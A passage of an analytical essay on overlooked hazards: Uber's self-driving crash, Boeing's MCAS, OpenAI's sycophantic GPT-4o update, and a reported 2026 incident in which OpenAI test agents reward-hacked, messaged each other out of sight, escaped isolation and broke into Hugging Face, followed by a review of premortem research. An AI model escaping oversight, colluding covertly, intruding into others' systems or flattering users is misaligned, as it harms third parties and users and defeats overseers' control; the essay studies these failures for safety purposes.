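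Just before the crash, on 13 March, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed executives and lawyers that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He blamed both the technology and the operators. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also proposed putting a second operator back in each car. The email shows that the operators' part in the failure was obvious beforehand, at least to an insider.

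The crash records that Uber gave the NTSB look much less alarming. They list 37 earlier crashes and incidents over about 18 months of self-driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller's rate would mean about 14 damaged cars in February alone. He may have counted minor damage, or damage while people were driving, but an executive who had seen only the official records could easily have thought he was exaggerating.

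Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with two operators per car, a camera that chimed when the driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 mph. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that they and Volvo's emergency braking no longer interfered with each other, and it left the braking on.

### Boeing's MCAS software

Boeing did far more safety analysis than Uber but still misjudged the hazard that mattered. Its 737 MAX airliner had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a slightly different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose tilted up too steeply relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

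On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed soon after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 triggered MCAS four times in about six minutes, and that aircraft also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, released Boeing's safety analysis of the stabiliser system with the hazard tables blacked out. Boeing used a functional hazard assessment to rate how serious the loss or malfunction of each function would be, a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to check what would happen if any single component failed, and fault trees to estimate the probability of combined failures. It concluded that the system met every US and European rule, and that after any single failure pilots could land safely "without requiring exceptional pilot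 skill or strength".

Accident investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under the European rules quoted in Boeing's analysis, a single failure must never be able to cause a catastrophic condition, whereas a major condition only has to be "remote". If Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a design in which one bad sensor could cause it.

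The rating in turn depended on how quickly pilots would react. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In its own assessments, Boeing concluded that taking longer than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who investigated the crashes, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken longer than that in a simulator. Boeing did not report this to the FAA or the airlines, and the rules did not require it to. Most airline pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had not told them.

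The committee's staff describe three flights on which a faulty sensor set off MCAS: the two crashes and the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its crash. On that earlier flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat realised what was happening and told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. So none of the three two-person crews regained control unaided, although the pilots on the crashed Lion Air flight each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Three flights are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the safety analysis relied on nearly every crew coping.

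The original rating may have been easier to defend because MCAS was much weaker at first. Boeing initially intended it only for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If a fault persisted, the software could also activate again each time the pilots corrected it.

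JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design changed. The documents Boeing sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. An engineer could therefore have checked each component correctly without asking what repeated, stronger commands would do to an aircraft near the ground. STPA, a method covered later, starts with such questions.

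Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a commentary on the panel's findings and the Lion Air accident report, adds that the analysis ignored how several persistent hazards could combine into something worse. The crews faced many confusing alarms as well as the moving stabiliser, so the four-second assumption was least realistic in the situation where safety most depended on it.

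In 2016, more than two years before the first crash, a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to check designs on its behalf asked about repeated activation of MCAS and how faulty sensor data would affect it. These specific concerns covered both of the main technical causes. According to the committee's staff, his colleagues dismissed them or failed to investigate them properly, and he did not take them to the FAA. The warning came from an insider, though, and nobody has reported how many other concerns Boeing's engineers raised that year that never led to a problem.

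MCAS is the clearest example here of a hazard that the developers listed but rated too low, so more brainstorming would not have helped much. Boeing needed to use ordinary airline crews to test its assumption about how pilots would react, and to reassess the rating when it made the software more powerful.

Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), its review of the aircraft's return to service, lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated activation as the first two safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that a meeting in September 2019 also led to a new document on how Boeing's hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems relate to each other. The board accepted the analysis,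 but it is telling that this explanation had to be written after two crashes.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic: it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people in a fragile state.

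OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief, and critics complained that it revealed little. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about what the company had and hadn't tested.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also spent time chatting with the model, which they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The people who wrote Hugging Face's model cards, by contrast, seldom mentioned malicious use. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

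None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk "for a while", and its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were also working on related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The update made the problem more likely. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, various signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, so this signal can favour flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked good when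 the company tested it separately.

The assumption behind the release was that users would dislike a worse model. This usually holds for wrong answers, but flattery is a fault that many people enjoy. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the update was sycophantic, and that a sycophantic update would do well in an A/B test 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a normal one. After a good result, the chance that the update was sycophantic would be

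0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

The numbers are invented, but whenever users prefer flattery, good ratings are a small reason to worry more about it, even though OpenAI treated them as reassurance.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good metrics and released the update. By the test of obviousness, the testers' remarks were too vague to count as a warning of this failure, though they were a good reason to investigate further. The Model Spec described the behaviour specifically but contained no prediction about the update.

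Outsiders had seen signs of trouble in earlier versions too. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the company's explanation, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says this had been going on for a while. But the article appeared after the scandal, so it is weaker evidence than a complaint from March would be.

The main problem was that people at OpenAI knew about this danger, but it never got onto the list of things to check before release. OpenAI also gave the testers' impressions too little weight once the measurements looked good.

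OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates and comment on them before the general release. The sycophancy tests are the easiest of these measures to check, but they cover only a fault that is already known. Blocking releases on testers' judgement could also catch unfamiliar faults, provided that managers keep that promise when the ratings are good and a launch is due.

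### What the three cases have in common

Uber left out a situation, Boeing made a wrong assumption about people, and OpenAI failed to measure a property of its model. These omissions call for different checks. Uber's software engineers could probably have found the missing situation by riding along with the operators for a week. Riding along on flights would not have worked for Boeing, because MCAS was supposed to activate so rarely that most pilots would never see it. Boeing needed a simulator trial in which a false activation surprised crews who had never heard of the system. At OpenAI, people who tried the model had already sensed a problem, but the company had no measurement of it to weigh against the user ratings.

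All three companies also relied on people to catch what their analysis had missed. Uber expected an operator to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, and Boeing expected pilots to diagnose within seconds a fault they had never heard of. OpenAI relied on users to object to answers that many of them liked. Each company had evidence against its assumption before the failure. Uber's operators had broken its phone rules, a Boeing test pilot had reacted slowly, and OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy.

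Each company had also already covered the missing point in another of its documents or courses. Uber taught its operators about jaywalkers. A Boeing requirements document stated that MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. In a day or two, a team could compare its hazard list with its training material, design requirements and published principles, and check which test covers each item. That would probably have exposed the gaps at Uber and OpenAI, though it would not have corrected Boeing's estimate of pilots' reactions.

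Someone had thought of the danger in each of these cases, but that is weak evidence that true failures of imagination are rare, because of how such cases come to light. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and an investigator with that many pages has a good chance of finding someone who worried about almost anything. A failure that nobody foresaw leaves no ignored email to find, so it makes a less memorable story.

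Like the Nimrod and Challenger inquiries, these cases start from a failure, so they can't show how often hazard lists work. It is also hard to judge OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers, because OpenAI did not say in either account whether they had felt uneasy about other updates. By May 2025 the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' unease in April was weak evidence of a problem if they had felt it about all five, but strong evidence if they had felt it only that once.

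## What was overlooked before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models left the isolated environment the company had set up for them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for answers to the tests.

Like the crash in Tempe, this failure happened during testing. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no system card would have covered it. OpenAI hasn't published its hazard list for such tests, but in August it released two detailed accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Readers can use these to compare what OpenAI's staff had seen with what they did about it.

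### What OpenAI's staff had seen

AI developers had known for years that models cheat on tests. They call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI points to its own work from a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI says reward hacking is present in all of today's leading language models.

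This test also gave models plenty of occasions to cheat. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators say that some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI worked out the connection afterwards, but it could have compiled the list of unsolved tasks from its earlier results.

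The first signs of trouble came two months before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-May | Began leaving messages for one another during training | No recorded response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One team saw both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Traced it to the cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
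| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Opened a security incident and closed the routes they had found |
| 7–8 July | Got out again by another route | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 19–20 July | Set off another alert, inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

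The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June already knew that agents in the test were passing messages. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the message system existed or see why it mattered. This may be partly because a hacking test sets off security alarms even when it is going well, so an alarm during one is weak evidence of trouble.

However, even weak evidence can justify a short halt. On 26 August, 37 days after it stopped the tests, OpenAI was still only slowly resuming some of its research. If a one-day halt on 27 June would have prevented that disruption, it was worthwhile at any chance of serious trouble above 1 in 37, or about 3%. Counting the harm to Hugging Face would lower that threshold, though the staff on call couldn't have known how long the later disruption would last.

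In July, staff treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. They closed the known routes, and the agents found a new one within a day or so of the restart. Repairing the software did nothing about the more important hazard, which was that the models kept looking for a way out.

OpenAI also could have used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags anything suspicious. The company used it on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the break-in. That would have been about nine days before the alert that led staff to stop the tests.

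The estimate is probably a little generous. It describes the monitoring OpenAI had in August, after the company had studied the incident for weeks and, for its review, used hindsight to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which didn't happen on 27 June.

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had tested the models without the safeguards used in its products in order to measure their full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but a weak one for leaving out a monitor, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm need not lower a model's score.

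### Warnings that reached executives

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (September 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response.

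The newspaper's reporters saw the emails, so the story doesn't depend only on the employees' memories. But it gives no exact dates and doesn't establish whether the emails were about the same tests that later went wrong.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), also relays the newspaper's account of two cases in which outside researchers had trouble getting OpenAI to listen. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI at first questioned its methods, and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, disparaged the effort in a shared chat channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report sat in the official channel until its analyst Patrick Wardle contacted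 Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

Both reports concerned people getting into OpenAI's systems, and both arrived in the month of the break-in or later, so neither was a warning of the Hugging Face incident. But they suggest that an outsider who had warned OpenAI about its tests in the spring might also have struggled to get an answer.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for concerns, and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers find. He added that the company had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster.

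Some complaints about security were much older. In November, AsiaOne published *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. Staff had taken concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. These employees mostly feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology, so their complaints were not a specific warning that models could break out. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

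### What outsiders had said beforehand

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued most strongly that the risk was obvious beforehand. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) called it an open secret among AI developers that "an incident like this has been expected for a long time". She published this on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part. Her claim may well be true, but she was recalling earlier expectations after the event, so hindsight bias could have shaped her account.

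Toner also says she told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that it is hard to grasp from Washington what the leading companies are trying to build. She adds that those companies don't know whether they will be able to steer what they build. Her concern was too broad for a security team to turn into a test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, has a post on cheating in evaluations of frontier models. OpenAI links to the post in the technical report, so it was out by late August, but it may not have been out before July. A separate evaluation by the Institute, which OpenAI cited on 21 July, found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly carry out long, complex cyber operations. That finding doesn't show whether the models would do so to get a better score.

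The paper introducing the test itself predates the break-in, since Willison dates it to 11 May. Its title asks whether AI agents can turn security flaws into real attacks, so researchers had the possibility in mind, though the question is again about ability. A hazard analysis of a generic AI laboratory followed in June (see the section on structured methods).

Some outsiders had the same blind spot as OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill drafted on 13 July would require developers to report certain dangerous events, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". On 13 July, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems as part of a structured test.

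The models' escape was obvious to insiders beforehand, because a team had watched agents reach the internet without permission in late May. But no equally specific warning has come to light that the models would then attack another company. OpenAI found in its review that agents had used other people's access to Hugging Face without permission in May, but it doesn't say that anyone noticed at the time.

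### Which kind of miss it was

OpenAI had thought of the general danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of Anthropic both told a Senate subcommittee that their companies were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control. OpenAI also lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks that the test environment's controls were meant to address. The company may have failed to imagine that a group of agents working on separate tasks would pool their discoveries, although one of its teams had seen the messages in May.

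OpenAI probably also rated the danger too low. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but none of these was rare in this test. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the models rarely gave up, and agents had been exchanging messages for most of the previous two months. OpenAI was also not the only developer affected, since Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. If they were right, any lower rating in force at the time was a mistake.

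The record best fits the explanation that people in the company knew about the danger, but their knowledge never changed the plan. The observation from late May didn't reach the people who needed it in July, much like the support engineer's closed ticket. The two employees' emails did reach the executives, who put the schedule first. Better rules for passing on concerns would help in the first case but not the second.

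The most specific warnings came from people inside OpenAI, which counts against a purely cognitive explanation such as pruning bias or the curse of knowledge. Judgement still played some part, because the staff on call in June had the main facts and didn't see what those facts meant.

This conclusion has the same weaknesses as any reached by working back from a failure. Inquiries also find insiders' warnings more easily than outsiders', because companies keep their own emails and alerts. The employees spoke to the newspaper anonymously, and OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts like the one on 27 June turned out to be harmless.

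### What OpenAI had changed by November

OpenAI made its first changes on 20 July, when it cut its research test environments off from outside networks and required stronger isolation for them. In August it announced that it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tool access at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said it was further tightening the isolation of its test environments and had begun writing clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Also in August, according to AsiaOne, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to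 work on security infrastructure.

In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts this as the third safety team the company has disbanded, and describes the break-in as the kind of event the team existed to anticipate. Spreading the work across groups could bring it closer to the researchers, but it could also lead each group to assume that another is handling a problem, as the computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed tended to do.

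In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed, 凤凰网 reports. The company paused training of its most advanced models. Days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. This is the best evidence so far that an insider's warning can now stop a release at OpenAI, though it is only one decision, made under heavy public scrutiny.

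By early November OpenAI was also inviting more outsiders to look for weaknesses. On 2 November it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to test its defences alongside its own teams. The next day Hale (2026) reported in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* that OpenAI was raising its rewards for researchers who find security flaws. Bigger rewards would address Wardle's complaint that $500 was too little, but not the reason his report had stalled, which was that nobody passed it to the right engineers.

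## Do premortems bring out more failures?

At Uber, Boeing and OpenAI, some employees noticed the danger before the failure, but what they knew didn't change the plan. A premortem is an easy way to bring out such knowledge. The team assumes that its plan has failed, and everyone writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the exercise because he thought too many people kept their doubts to themselves during planning.

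### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally keep quiet about.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one new reason, until the team has recorded them all.
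5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's earlier version, from a 2003 book, is more theatrical. *The Pre-Mortem*, the National Weather Service's adaptation for American forecasters, has the leader pretend to look into a crystal ball and see a disaster so bad that the team members no longer speak to each other. The exercise takes about an hour, and the team reviews its list every three or four months.

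Klein expects a premortem to work better than asking what might go wrong, for two reasons. People can think of more causes for a failure when they treat it as certain. And because the leader has asked for reasons for the failure, someone who criticises the plan is doing the task well rather than being disloyal.

A premortem treats failure as certain, which could help a team think of a hazard that nobody had considered. It also gives people permission to criticise, which helps when someone already knows about a hazard, like the support engineer who watched an agent delete a database and closed the ticket. In both of Klein's success stories, somebody already knew. One team was preparing software for military planners, and a member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut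 but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other story, an executive pointed out that the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Klein chose these stories, and the same facts might have come out soon anyway.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein supports premortems by citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

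Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein added the word "correctly" when he described the finding.

A premortem can make a hazard list longer without adding any real problems. Suppose an ordinary session yields 10 reasons for failure, 4 of them real problems. A premortem that yields 13 reasons is no improvement if still only 4 are real. A list that is 30% longer contains more real problems only if the share that are real stays above 1/1.3, or about 77%, of what it was.

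Klein's version of the claim has spread widely, and some writers have changed it further. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends premortems to machine-learning developers and gives a figure of 30% for the ability to identify reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study in American health clinics, describes the 30% as a gain in the accuracy of identifying outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* describes it as "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is a probability rather than a gain. Mitchell and colleagues wrote more cautiously, in a passage that the Journal of Accountancy quotes, only that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making".

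Their experiments also separately varied two things that a premortem combines: whether an event was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or uncertain. Timing made little difference. Certainty had a strong effect, and people explained a sure event at greater length and referred more often to specific incidents. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people gave, not how long they spent on it.

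If that is right, a team doesn't need to imagine itself in the future. Asking "Our agent deleted a customer's database. How did it happen?" should work as well. But this is an inference, because Mitchell and colleagues tested explanations of events, not project reviews.

### What the trials measured

Researchers have since tested premortems directly, but they have measured four different outcomes.

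| Outcome | Participants | Result with a premortem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower confidence | 178 students judging a flu plan | Fell about twice as much as with lists of drawbacks |
| Lower confidence | 53 students judging a security plan | Fell more than in the other two groups (*d* = 0.81) |
| Lower confidence | 2,345 people with predictions or personal goals | Lower, especially compared with imagining success |
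| More reasons | 72 people judging their own group's plan | No significant difference from imagining the worst case |
| More reasons | 82 people judging an unfamiliar plan | More than when imagining the worst case |
| Better reasons | 101 managers and engineers assessing a torpedo fuse | More risks that experts rated creative and plausible |
| Fewer later failures | 52 army cadets on field exercises | Fewer errors |

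Of these outcomes, lower confidence has the most evidence but is the least useful to a developer. Collins describes a study in which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave students a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu epidemic and assigned them to one of five conditions. Confidence fell most among those who did a premortem, and it also recovered most in that group when the students went on to write solutions.

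*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) used a simpler plan, in which everyone at a university has five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely (the premortem), some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed in confidence from the students who did the unrelated task.

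People who explain how an event might happen tend to find it more likely afterwards, so an hour spent explaining failure could lower confidence in any plan. A useful review should lower confidence more in a bad plan than in a good one. Each of these experiments used a single plan, so neither can show whether a premortem has this effect. Lower confidence would still help an overly optimistic team, which might then keep looking for problems.

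The evidence is mixed on whether premortems bring out more reasons a plan might fail. Two experiments from Veinott's university compared a premortem with asking for the worst-case scenario. When people judged a complex plan that was new to them, the premortem produced more reasons. When members of student organisations judged their own group's plan for an engineering task, the premortem changed the kinds of reasons and solutions they gave but made no significant difference to the number. The second experiment is more relevant to developers writing a hazard list, because they are also judging their own plan. But the experiments differed in other ways, including the task.

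Gallop and Bischoff (2016) ran the best test of whether the reasons are any good. They trained experienced programme managers and engineers in either premortems or brainstorming and put them in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

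The premortem teams found significantly more such risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the rare, potentially catastrophic problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario. This is the closest any of the trials comes to testing for missed failures, because the panel could compare each team's list with what had happened. Gallop (2018) reports in a dissertation on the comparison, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", so presumably not in all of them.

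With 101 people in teams of that size, there can't have been more than 25 teams, or about a dozen for each method. The comparison with brainstorming may also overstate the premortem's advantage. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than people working alone. In Klein's procedure, everyone writes alone first. If Gallop and Bischoff's premortem teams did the same, some of their advantage may have come from working alone first rather than from imagining failure. In a fair test, both groups would write alone and differ only in the question they answered.

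Only the study of cadets measured how plans turned out. Teams of cadets planned and carried out six timed field exercises, sometimes with a premortem and sometimes with a standard military check of the plan. In *Premortem light*, which appears to be an earlier report on the same study, each team used a short premortem for half of its challenges and its usual method for the rest, so differences in ability between teams could not explain the result. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and took no longer overall.

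That is encouraging, but failures in a field exercise are easy to see and happen within minutes. An AI product can run for months before a rare hazard does any harm. None of the trials tracked a real project's failures after a premortem.

### Blaming the weather

The largest set of trials, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), gives some reason for caution. Gandhi ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which participants predicted basketball playoffs, made fantasy football predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem were less confident, but they also blamed their imagined failures more on things they could not control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than other participants to take steps to improve their results, such as doing more research.

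Klein's own examples fit this pattern. In one session, executives blamed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project on the chief executive retiring or a government agency revising its policies, neither of which was the fault of anyone in the room.

However, a tendency to blame outsiders could be partly useful for hazard lists. Fraudsters are outside a developer's control, and malicious use was the largest gap between developers' model cards and recorded incidents. But a team might write "criminals misused it" and stop there. For each outside cause, the leader could ask what the team had built that let it do harm, though nobody has tested whether that question helps.

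Even a good hazard list may not change the decision to go ahead. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a premortem on a plan about to go ahead won't lead anyone to abandon it, though they will probably adjust it in useful ways. That is fine for a project with fixable flaws but less reassuring when the right decision is to stop, as it was for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in June 2026.

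### Recent trials and AI projects

There appear to be no published trials of the premortem itself since 2023, and none at any date that used an AI project. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest recent experiment, in which 119 teams of three solved puzzles. Some teams first held an "event preview", where they discussed five questions about the task ahead. One question was what could get in the way, but the emphasis was on success. The preview appeared to improve performance and communication. The other teams had no preparatory discussion, so the result doesn't show whether imagining success works better than imagining failure.

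Practitioners are more enthusiastic. The EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* reports that a contractor at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina found that premortems had "greatly enhanced" its teams' ability to identify risks. Miller, who led outside reviews of US military concepts from 2002 to 2007, says the reviewers learned something new from the premortem in every one of a couple of dozen reviews. But both were judging a method they had chosen to use, and it is easy to learn "something new" from an hour's discussion among experts.

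*Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a similar exercise in a pilot workshop on AI governance. Groups worked out how people could misuse a proposed capability and then looked for ways to reduce the risks. The organisers found that groups took the misuse exercise more seriously when they knew from the start that constructive work would follow. McDermott (2023) similarly advises premortem leaders to finish with ways of avoiding failure, so that the session doesn't end in gloom.

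A proper trial of premortems with AI developers would not be hard to run, because half of the data may already exist. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) draws on eight workshops in which 45 AI practitioners listed the risks of chatbot companions. The organisers designed the workshops to resemble a typical company's early risk meetings and gave participants no list to start from. Each workshop lasted an hour and three quarters, and the groups produced 244 distinct risks, or about 30 per workshop. Researchers could run eight more workshops with similar people, the same time limit and a premortem question. If the 30% figure applied, they would get about 40 risks per workshop. They could then check both sets of risks against later incidents.

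### Murphyjitsu

Murphyjitsu is a version of the premortem for individuals. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, and is popular on the forum LessWrong. The name combines jiu-jitsu with Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. In *Murphyjitsu* (2022), an instructor posting as CFAR!Duncan describes the steps. The planner chooses a goal, writes a plan concrete enough to picture, and imagines a message from the future saying that the plan failed. If the message doesn't shock them, they think of a plausible story about what went wrong and change the plan to prevent it. They repeat this until failure would shock them.

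The post reports some academic support for individual steps, and strong anecdotal support "but no formal research" for the whole. The academic support comes mainly from Mitchell and colleagues, whose 30% figure was for the number of reasons. The other mechanism Klein proposed doesn't help a person working alone, who has nobody to contradict. Keysor and colleagues compared individual with group premortems and found no significant difference in how far confidence fell. But their experiment had only 43 students, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large difference, of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more.

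The weakest part of Murphyjitsu is its rule to stop once failure would be shocking. A person can be shocked by a failure because the plan is sound or because they have never come across that kind of failure. A developer who has never seen an agent delete a database would be shocked if one did, and so would stop looking for failures too early. The post itself warns that people have confident intuitions even about situations they have never experienced. For example, people skidding on ice for the first time often slam on the brakes, which makes the skid worse. The rule can also keep people from ever stopping. In *I have the suspicion that everyone is secretly a master*, a commenter describes never reaching the point of shock, because running out of energy was always a likely way for any plan to fail.

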